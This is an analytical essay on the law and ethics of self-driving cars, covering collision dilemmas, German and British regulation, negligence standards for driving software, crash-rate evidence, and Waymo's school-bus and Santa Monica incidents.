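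The commission had more trouble deciding whether the number of victims should count. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". In one passage of its report, it relies on a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court forbade the state to sacrifice innocent passengers by shooting down hijacked airliners. In another, it presents the ex ante contractualist argument that a program that lowers everybody's risk equally is in the interest even of those it will eventually harm, since nobody knows beforehand who they will be. The commission did not fully accept this argument, but suggested that a car might aim for fewer victims when several people were already in danger. It acknowledged that its members had not reached agreement.

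The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 adopted the less controversial parts. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it must endanger one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act neither forbids a car to count lives nor requires it to save the larger number. A 2022 decree added that a car may not rank the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes executive's suggestion in 2016 that the company's cars would save the people inside them first.

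The Act does not clearly resolve the cyclist case. Braking and swerving each endanger a life, personal characteristics are irrelevant, and the general duty to reduce harm is compatible with several programs. Kirchmair mainly objects that this leaves life-and-death decisions to manufacturers. He argues that the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to decide such questions themselves, and that rules for software have to be more precise than rules for people. He also thinks the hijacked airliner is a misleading model, because shooting it down is certain to kill the passengers, while each of a car's options carries only a probability of injury. He thinks Article 2 does not prohibit programs that protect the greater number.

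He is right about the gap, and the point about probabilities is good. But legislators may not be able to fill the gap with numbers, because they would need to know how likely each manoeuvre is to hurt each person, and Gerdes thinks cars will not have that information. A narrower provision about leaving the lane, like the one D'Amato and colleagues propose, would be easier to write and enforce.

### Companies and the price of harm

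Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, doubts that companies will consult philosophers about such collisions. He expects profit-seeking companies to program their cars to minimise liability. He draws on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who advised anyone who wanted to understand the law to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about what he might have to pay or whether he might go to jail.

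In one example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road. The car must either hit them or swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. Under strict liability, the company pays for everyone it injures, so swerving is cheaper. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, victims who were partly at fault recover nothing, so hitting the teenagers is cheaper, even though the moral facts are the same.

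The incentive is stranger still in most American states, which now reduce a victim's compensation in proportion to fault and refuse it altogether once the victim bears more than about half the blame. Suppose the company is otherwise liable and all six injuries would cost the same to compensate. If the company expects a jury to put the five teenagers' fault at 40%, hitting them would cost it the equivalent of three full payments and swerving would cost one, so it saves money if the car swerves. If it expects 60%, hitting them would cost nothing, so it saves money if the car carries straight on.

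Casey's account is a useful warning, but it predicts little where the law is unsettled. A company cannot work out from liability rules what to do about the cyclist if no court has decided whether such a swerve is careless. His opening example, the Mercedes episode, also fits his theory poorly. The company disowned the remark within days, saying its executive had been misquoted, although nobody's liability had changed. Casey mentions media backlash only in a footnote, among the complications he sets aside.

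A different problem arises where the law puts too low a price on bad behaviour. American courts base much of the compensation for a death on the victim's lost earnings, so a car that minimised liability would hit a pensioner rather than a surgeon. German law forbids this. Speeding is illegal but seldom punished, and Gerdes reports that some people in the industry want automated cars to speed when human drivers do. Casey proposes that citizens change the law until the cheapest behaviour is also the right one. Lawlor replies that they would first have to work out what is right, so the ethical argument would move from the company to the legislature.

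### How the law changes opinion

Legislators who consult the public on how a driverless car should act in an unavoidable collision may get answers partly shaped by existing law. Huang tested this on 952 American adults in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*. In his story, a tree falls in front of a driverless car piloted by an AI system called Charlie, which swerves towards two cyclists. Charlie can either seriously injure both cyclists or crash into a ditch and seriously injure its passenger, and it chooses the ditch. Before learning of the choice, each participant read one of three randomly assigned statements about the law. They then judged Charlie's decision.

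| What participants read about the law | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars must put their own passengers first | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Cars must minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| The law says nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

Participants were more likely to call the sacrifice morally required if they thought the law required cars to minimise casualties, and more likely to call it prohibited if they thought the law put passengers first. But although Charlie had broken the law in the first group's case, more than four-fifths of that group still found its choice permissible or required. An earlier experiment by Huang, about a person who can divert a runaway train, also found that knowing the law affected people's judgements. Among the participants who condemned Charlie's choice, 66% held the company that created Charlie partly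 responsible, 43% the lawmakers, 32% the car's owner and 11% Charlie itself.

Huang points out that this could produce a feedback loop, in which adopting a rule increases public approval of it. Kirchmair cites surveys to show that the public wants cars to save the greater number and that German law does not match this preference. If Huang's result holds in real life, some of that disagreement might fade as people got used to the Act. Approval might also grow for a mistaken rule, so growing approval would be weak evidence that a legislature had chosen well. Huang cautions that his participants judged one imaginary accident under laws they had just read about.

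### Fewer dilemmas, and less severe ones

Huang had to write his story carefully to stop people changing the subject. He used a falling tree partly so that they would not answer that Charlie should have been driving more slowly. For many dilemmas that answer is correct, and the cyclist case shows how far it goes. The car faces a choice only when the cyclist moves out too close for it to brake in time but far enough ahead for it to steer round. On the same assumptions as before, that range shrinks quickly as the car slows down:

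| Speed of the car | Distance needed to steer round the cyclist | Distance needed to brake in time | Range in which only steering works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 19.2 m | 28.2 m | 9 m |
| 60 km/h | 12.8 m | 14.4 m | 1.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 9.6 m | 9.1 m | none |

At 50 km/h the car can still hit the cyclist, but it no longer has to choose between the cyclist and the oncoming driver, because whenever it could avoid the cyclist by steering, it could also brake in time. If the cyclist moves out only 4 metres ahead, they collide before the car can react. Precaution could then have changed only the speed of the collision, to 30 km/h instead of 60.

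Precaution can therefore prevent some dilemmas but not all. Slowing to 50 km/h near every bicycle on a country road may be more than reasonable care requires, and no sensible speed would prevent a tree from falling or a truck from crossing the centre line. Somebody has to decide in advance what the car does in these cases. Under the negligence standard, we can judge whether they decided carefully, for instance whether they simulated the manoeuvre and knew how often it would fail. The standard alone does not determine how much risk a car may move from one person to another, so Lawlor and Kauppinen can disagree about the ditch without either being careless.

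Even Charlie's dilemma began with an earlier choice, the car's swerve to avoid a falling tree. If the car could detect the two cyclists when the tree began to fall, the rule D'Amato and colleagues proposed would have forbidden that swerve. It would have required the car to stay in its lane, heading for the tree, and brake as hard as it could.

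## Careful compared with whom

Negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person in the same circumstances. When software is driving, a court or regulator has to decide who or what takes that person's place, and the choice can decide the case. Suppose average drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, careful drivers have 2, and the best driving software has 1. A system with 3 is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one, and it has three times the injury crash rate of the best software.

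### The careful and competent driver

Britain and the United Nations have both chosen as their benchmark the careful and competent driver, a human who adjusts speed and position to visible risks before any emergency begins. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer with them than without them. The government published a draft in June 2026 in a public consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was to close on 9 September, and the final version should go to Parliament for approval in 2027.

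The Law Commissions, which review the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, had earlier proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. The government prefers the first standard to the average because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. Some respondents thought the first standard was still too low for machines that never get tired. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding more than the international rules would delay self-driving vehicles and their safety benefits.

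The draft describes careful driving in terms of behaviour and sets no target for crashes. Its ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one, judging that British fleets would at first be too small to give statistically significant results, that a fair benchmark was hard to set because risk varies between types of road, and that collision figures arrive too late to help officials decide whether to authorise a vehicle. An examiner can assess behaviour before authorisation. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

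The drawback of this approach is that it is somewhat vague. People who discussed the British standard in government workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and a principle that cars should respond to hazards "proactively" doesn't specify how much they should slow down beside a parked van.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems also requires them to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A UN forum voted for it in June 2026, and UN News (2026) reported that it would take effect in about a month. But a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the countries concerned six months to object. The regulation becomes law after that unless more than a fifth of them object, so in early December 2026 it is still a draft.

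Manufacturers may be able to interpret the UN standard in different ways. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal that would let them either compare the system with a reference driver or assess the system's own behaviours. If the reference driver is a model that takes over only when a hazard appears, the comparison will test how fast the car reacts but not whether it was already going too fast. That distinction matters in the case of a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica.

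### Human duties and the reasonable computer

A court deciding who pays for a particular collision could apply a similar standard. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) summarises a proposal by Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor. They would hold the driving software, which they call a "computer driver", to the same standard of negligence as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible for any breach. The benchmark is a reasonable driver, who may be better than the average one. Victims could still claim that a product was defective, but would not have to do so after every ordinary collision.

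*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives an example of what the proposal would change. A car's owner is asleep in a reclining seat, as the manufacturer invited owners to do in its advertising. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing, and the police arrest the owner. A human driver who did this would almost certainly be negligent. Under the proposal, the pedestrian's family could argue that the computer driver was negligent too and claim against its manufacturer, without having to find the fault in millions of lines of code.

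In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes applying the reasonable person standard to AI systems of every kind. She distinguishes reasonable from average, since the average person may occasionally text while driving and a reasonable person would not. She adds that developers should study the types of mistakes a system makes as well as the number, including whether a person could understand a mistake and limit the damage. Two cars with the same crash rate could differ in this respect. Other drivers can learn to allow for a car that hesitates at junctions, but they can hardly do so for one that sometimes stops on a motorway for no visible reason.

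Rane uses a 1949 case, *United Novelty Co v Daniels*, to answer developers who say nobody could have predicted what their system did. A young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A rat ran out of one machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The court held his employer liable because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline there, even if the rat's role in it was not. Rane applies the same reasoning to models known to behave erratically, much as Choi does to volatile systems.

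She also suggests that human standards should be only a minimum where the stakes are highest, as in policing. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, goes further and would eventually judge people by what machines can do. He argues that holding drivers liable only when they are careless, but manufacturers liable even when no one was, discourages companies from replacing drivers with safer machines. He would therefore apply negligence to any autonomous machine whose supplier can show that it is safer than a reasonable person, and would judge the machine's conduct rather than its design. The problem may be smaller than he assumes, since Choi observes that courts already decide most product cases by something close to negligence.

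Abbott's second, more radical step would apply once machines are safer than people and a practical substitute for them. Courts would then ask what a computer would have done in a human defendant's place. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. A computer that reacts in half a second stops in about 9 metres. A person who needs a second and a half to react travels 12.5 metres before braking, hits the child, and would be liable under Abbott's rule despite having driven as well as a human can at that speed. To stop in time, the driver would have had to slow to about 22 km/h beforehand.

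Abbott accepts that a person's best efforts would no longer be enough. People could still drive, but at their own risk. He points out that negligence has always used an objective standard, and the farmer with the smouldering hayrick lost his case even though he had done his best. But ordinary people could have met the standard the farmer failed to meet, whereas nobody can acquire a computer's reactions. The rule would in effect charge people for driving themselves, and the burden would be greatest for those who could not afford a self-driving car or lived where none operated.

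### A standard that moves with the traffic

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an algorithm would count as negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of activity. Diamantis argues that comparing algorithms only with humans would set too low a bar for tasks that machines do better, and that there are often too few similar algorithms to compare them only with each other.

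Some invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose humans have 4 injury crashes per million miles and machines have 1. If machines drive a share *m* of all miles, the standard is

(1 − m) × 4 + m × 1 = 4 − 3m.

A new system that has 2 crashes per million miles would fare as follows:

| Share of miles driven by machines | Standard (injury crashes per million miles) | Result for a system with 2 |
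|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | Passes |
| 50% | 2.5 | Passes |
| 90% | 1.3 | Fails |

The system starts to fail the test when machines drive more than two thirds of all miles, even though it is no more dangerous than before. This is sensible if better systems are available and the company could have improved its own. It also gives companies a reason to keep improving, whereas a fixed human benchmark stops doing so once they pass it.

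Diamantis says the rule would encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those. That is true if a new system replaces a cross-section of existing traffic, because any system with a below-average crash rate lowers the average. It is less clear if the system replaces only human drivers. If machines drove 90% of miles, a system with 2 crashes per million miles would halve the crashes of any human drivers it replaced, but it would still fail the rule's test.

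Luck can also distort a new system's crash rate. On the same invented figures, a system with a true rate of 2 crashes per million miles has about a one-in-seven chance of having four or more in its first million miles, which would put it above the 3.7 standard. A system with a true rate of 5, which ought to fail, has about a one-in-four chance of having three or fewer. Such errors largely disappear over hundreds of millions of miles, and the crash rate is then good evidence of the risk a company was running.

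A combined rate also leaves out how each injury happened. As Diamantis states the rule, a system with a low enough rate would not be negligent even if it caused some of its injuries by running red lights, for which a court would blame a human driver. The same car can therefore be negligent under the careful driver standard but not under the combined rate.

### What Waymo's crash record supports

The best evidence on crash rates comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Waymo counts crashes per mile, regardless of fault, and compares that rate with a human rate estimated from police-reported crashes in the areas where it operates.

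Earlier studies cited in *Automated vehicles* point the same way. Waymo's peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were down 92%, and those involving cyclists and motorcyclists were down 82% each. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. It used a different kind of record, so it is a useful check on the crash figures.

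The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so these results do not directly compare Waymo's cars with careful drivers. But careful drivers would need an injury rate less than a fifth of the benchmark to match Waymo's cars, so the cars probably do well against careful drivers too by that measure.

Deaths are harder to assess. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one per 74 million miles, which would mean between three and four deaths over 270 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate would still have one death or none about one time in eight, so even a very low count would be weak evidence that its rate was lower. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each, and they said that meaningful results on deaths might take about a hundred times as many. Waymo has now driven that far, but much of it with older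 software. A new release can bring a new fault to every car in the fleet within weeks, and that fault may barely change an average taken over several years.

These figures bear on a test usually called positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to do less harm overall than human driving. Germany's Ethics Commission made it a condition for licensing automated vehicles in 2017. Koopman and Widen think it is necessary but much harder to establish than it sounds. In Pennsylvania, for instance, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. A company whose cars stayed on the safest roads could look far better than the state average without driving any better than a person would there.

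The age of the cars matters too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ordinary traffic has 4 injury crashes per million miles, and that new cars with automatic emergency braking have 3 when people drive them and 3.6 when software does. The software-driven cars crash 10% less often than ordinary traffic, but 20% more often than the same cars driven by people. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the better brakes offset the worse driving. They think it is most likely in systems that a person has to supervise, which makes it a smaller concern for robotaxis.

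### Who gets hurt, and how

Even a perfectly measured reduction in harm would not satisfy Koopman and Widen. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death is caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. Few people would accept either result, although both involve far fewer deaths than today.

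The first example is about who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen want companies to minimise any transfer of risk from one group to another, especially to vulnerable people such as children, pedestrians and road workers. Under the draft British principles, self-driving vehicles should likewise avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. Waymo's figures are reassuring about pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, since injuries to both have fallen steeply. They are much weaker evidence about a smaller group, such as children at bus stops, because human drivers injure too few of them for a change to stand out.

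How the harm comes about also matters. Courts do not let a good record cancel a careless act, so a driver with 40 blameless years is still liable for running a red light. Koopman and Widen remark that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want computer drivers to behave negligently only in a vanishingly small number of cases, however good their overall statistics are.

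Koopman and Widen also object to letting a company rely on legal blame alone. If robotaxis braked for no visible reason and other cars rear-ended them twice as often as usual, the drivers behind might be at fault every time, but the robotaxis would still be making the road more dangerous. Koopman and Widen therefore want two comparisons with human drivers, one for the crashes a car caused and one for all the crashes it was in. Waymo's method makes the second comparison, because it counts crashes regardless of fault.

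### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's encounters with school buses are a good test of this disagreement because the company has an excellent crash record, and its cars repeatedly broke traffic law around the buses with no reported collisions. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 17 October, noting that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and that similar earlier incidents were likely.

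Waymo explained the cause in a December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This design became dangerous only in combination with an August software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

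The engineers found the problem in October, and Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations connected with the fault. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the incidents and information on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles. The filing gives no figures for the human rate, but Waymo did not treat that rate as a reason to avoid a recall. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes a company statement that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

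The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile recorded 19 incidents. According to the district's letter, which The Robot Report quotes, one happened while a student was still in the road. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students travelled to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused.

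An incident on 12 January 2026, after the recall, shows how much the choice of comparator matters. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth car passed while it waited for a reply. The assistant wrongly answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

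Five human drivers broke the law at that bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Compared with those drivers, the Waymo car did rather well. A careful driver would have stayed where they were until the bus withdrew its stop arms, as Texas law requires, so by that standard the car failed. Under Diamantis's rule, the incident would not count, because nobody was hurt.

The Hand formula shows why an act can be careless even if it never affects the crash statistics. Using the official values from earlier, waiting another minute costs one passenger about 36 cents. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every million passes kills a child. The expected loss from each pass is then $13.70, nearly 40 times the cost of waiting. Yet a fleet that passed 1,000 stopped buses a year would kill a child only about once in a thousand years, and no comparison of crash rates would detect that. Someone who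 cares mainly about total harm could fairly argue for keeping the fleet running despite this small risk, because it prevents many other injuries. But that does not justify passing the bus, since the car can wait and still prevent those injuries.

Federal regulators also tend to work risk by risk. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA normally looks for an unreasonable risk in a specific feature, and that banning a whole vehicle because of its overall crash rate would be a dramatic departure from its practice. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on Waymo's cars, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked. It wrote that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the query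 covered 2,895 vehicles.

This doesn't prove the update was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the query came almost a year after it, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the cars were passing buses much less often. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period. The January incident also had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a person. But the later incidents show that the problem continued after Waymo knew about it, which makes the company's precautions harder to defend than they were in September 2025.

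### The cost of demanding care every time

The main reply to Koopman and Widen is that demanding careful conduct in every act could delay a technology that saves lives overall. They attribute the best-known version of this argument to a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. According to Koopman and Widen, Kalra and Groves treated any measurable reduction in deaths, even 10%, as a reason to deploy sooner. On this view, a regulator who holds back a safer car until it is nearly perfect is responsible for the injuries that human drivers cause in the meantime.

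When Koopman and Widen wrote, they could answer that companies were asking people to accept risks now in return for safer roads later, and nobody knew whether or when the roads would become safer. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, much sooner than the average human death rate would suggest. Waymo's record since they wrote has weakened this answer, at least for Waymo, because its cars are already in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

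Delay could lead to injuries, as the Austin district's request illustrates. Suppose a tenth of Waymo's two million weekly miles fell at the start and end of the school day, and human drivers took over those trips in every city. If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, an invented figure, and Waymo had 82% fewer, the suspension would lead to about two extra injury crashes every three weeks. Nobody had reported a collision with a child at a stopped bus, so a suspension everywhere could easily have caused more injuries than it prevented. A suspension on only a few streets with many bus stops would have led to far fewer extra crashes.

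The argument is weaker against requiring the cars to wait. Waymo wrote and installed its first update within weeks, without taking the fleet off the road. It could also program its cars to stay stopped whenever they are unsure about a school bus, and require a second person to confirm any instruction to proceed. These measures would delay some passengers and perhaps some traffic, but would not postpone the benefits of automated driving by years.

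Crash rates are most useful for deciding how long a company may keep operating while it looks for a remedy that works. Immediately withdrawing a fleet with Waymo's record would probably do more harm than good. A fleet with the same fault that was no safer than human drivers would offer no safety benefit to offset the risk to the children.

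## The Santa Monica collision: quick reaction or earlier caution

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Her injuries were minor. Waymo defended the car by pointing to how quickly it braked once she appeared, while the federal regulator opened an investigation into how cautiously it had been driving before then. The car may have reacted well after driving with too little caution.

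### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest public account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the Waymo car and a school security camera. The car had just let a passenger out in front of the school on Pearl Street. It turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board and drove north at 17 mph. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at the junction. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went round the front of her vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and did not need an ambulance.

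The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

Other accounts differ on the stationary vehicles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, says that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and that several vehicles were double-parked nearby, where a crossing guard and other children were also present. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), mentions only vehicles stopped in the opposing lane. These may be the same vehicles, since a car waiting in a queue could look double-parked while a parent lets a child out. A double-parked car is a clearer sign than an ordinary queue that somebody may step out, but outside a school at half past eight in the morning,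 a driver should expect children to get out of either.

According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. They also said that first responders had not reported any injuries, though Waymo later reported minor ones. Where she crossed might matter in a claim for damages, but it is little evidence of how cautious the car was, because a careful driver near a school allows for children who cross in the wrong place.

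### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph, so the difference could matter a great deal to a child.

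The model is called NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired with eyes on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how Waymo uses it. The model has two parts, a response time and an evasive manoeuvre. The response time is not a fixed number. It depends on the "ramp-up time", which runs from the start of the surprising event to the end of the stimulus, and the relationship is a straight line fitted to data on human drivers who were watching the road:

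response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

The ramp-up time is long when a car drifts slowly out of its lane, because at first it might only be wandering, and short when a child runs out from behind an SUV, so the modelled driver responds sooner to the child. Changing the intercept is roughly like choosing a faster or slower group of human drivers, and Waymo uses a faster group for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

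NIEON is a demanding benchmark in two respects. The researchers simulate braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keep whichever gives the best outcome, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing how each would turn out. The modelled driver is also never distracted, and Kusano and colleagues say that nobody drives like that all the time.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) ran the main published test of Waymo's software against a modelled human driver, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 conflicts in which someone else did something sudden and dangerous. The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions, and the modelled human prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the modelled human, and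 did better in every conflict. Sixteen simulations is a small sample, but the results make it plausible that the car in Santa Monica reacted better than an attentive person would have.

Much of this research comes from Waymo, whose employees wrote both studies. A related paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that the company funded part of the research at Delft University of Technology. Waymo's involvement is no reason to reject the model, but outsiders cannot check the 14 mph figure because the company's post about the collision does not give the response time or braking that produced it.

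### When the clock starts

Response time has to be measured from some starting point, and *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often lacks a clear signal to serve as one. The paper instead measures from the first surprising evidence of an event that requires a response. In Santa Monica, that was presumably when the girl began to come out from behind the Suburban.

The model "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the automated system, as Scanlon and colleagues put it, so everything before that moment comes from the car under test. The modelled human approached the gap at 17 mph because the Waymo car did. Comparing 14 mph with 6 mph gives evidence about two reactions to the same emergency, but it cannot show whether a careful human would have been driving at 17 mph.

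Scanlon and colleagues had a good reason for this design, since they distinguish avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun, and they wanted to measure only the second. Waymo's post applied the result to a real collision without mentioning this limitation. Kusano and colleagues go further in defending NIEON as a benchmark. They define reasonable human driving as attentive and unimpaired, although a driver who meets that definition can still pass a school too fast.

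Other researchers also take the approach speed as given. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving software responds to hazards inserted into its path, counts a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 metres per second squared from the car's initial speed could not prevent it. When the hazard was half a second ahead, 22% of the cases in one dataset and 28% in another were unavoidable, but none were when the software had more warning. Whether a collision counts as unavoidable therefore depends heavily on how early the analysis begins.

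Waymo (2026) describes a newer model, ReD, which is meant to simulate a careful and competent driver's whole process of perceiving and acting, whereas NIEON models when a person might react. If ReD chooses its own speed when approaching a hazard, Waymo could use it to examine the approach as well as the braking.

### Koopman on "unavoidable" crashes

Koopman, the engineer who proposed the "computer driver" standard with Widen, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the proper comparison is with a careful and competent driver. He says such a driver would have seen a school at drop-off time, with children about and vehicles blocking the view, and would have slowed down before any particular child appeared. Waymo's post stressed that the girl had entered the road suddenly. Koopman replies that a pedestrian can hardly come out from behind an SUV any other way, and that it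 is normal for children to do so at drop-off time.

Koopman makes the same argument about a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, which hit the opening door of a parked car six days earlier. Zoox said contact was unavoidable. He asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open, perhaps because someone had just parked on a busy shopping street, and slowed down or moved over.

In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. The comparison is imperfect, since age groups also differ in when, where and how much they drive, but it suggests that fast reactions cannot make up for poor judgement about risk. He also thinks a careful driver might have taken a different route.

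Koopman acknowledges that he does not know whether the car had adapted to its surroundings. He assumes that companies present their cars in the most favourable light, so he gives Waymo no credit for caution it has not claimed. That is a fair way to read a press statement, but Waymo's silence is weak evidence of what the car did. The car was going 8 mph below the limit, and it may have been driving slowly because of the school or because it was still accelerating after the turn.

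### Six metres and one second

A short calculation shows how much a lower speed would have mattered. A car travelling at speed *v* that reacts after time *t* and brakes at a constant rate *a* slows to speed *u* over a distance of

distance = v·t + (v² − u²)/2a.

The investigators have not published the car's reaction time or its braking rate, so both have to be assumed. Suppose the car reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 7 metres per second squared. In metres per second, 17 mph is 7.60 and 6 mph is 2.68, which gives

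7.60 × 0.3 + (7.60² − 2.68²)/14 ≈ 2.3 + 3.6 = 5.9 metres.

On these assumptions, the girl came into view about 6 metres ahead of the car, and it reached her one second later. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 3 metres in that time, roughly the distance from the queue to the car's far headlight, so the assumptions are at least plausible.

Setting *u* to zero gives the speed from which the car could have stopped within the same 5.9 metres, which is about 16 mph. At 15 mph, it would have stopped with about 70 centimetres to spare. Such a small reduction matters because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The car had already lost about seven eighths of its energy when it hit the girl, and braking from 16 mph instead would have removed almost all the rest.

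This result hardly depends on the assumed reaction time and braking rate. With reaction times from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds and braking rates from 5 to 9 metres per second squared, the estimated distance ranges from about 3.6 to 8.9 metres, but the car could still have stopped from about 16 mph. This is because changing either assumption changes the estimated distance and the distance needed to stop by similar amounts. The impact speed matters more, and that figure comes from Waymo, since the NTSB has published only the starting speed of 17 mph. If the car had hit her at 8 mph, it would have needed to start at about 15.5 mph to stop in time.

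The formula also treats the girl as a fixed obstacle at a fixed distance. She was hit near the headlight furthest from the queue, so she had almost crossed the car's path. A car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping. But a slower car would have reached the gap at a different moment, and could have been closer when she ran out.

Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car had probably been over the limit moments earlier, because it was doing 17 mph so soon after a 15 mph zone. That is possible, but the NTSB has not said so. By the same figures, if the car was 6 metres from the girl when she appeared, it was also about 6 metres past the end of the slower zone. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at about 1 metre per second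 squared.

### Slower approach or faster reaction

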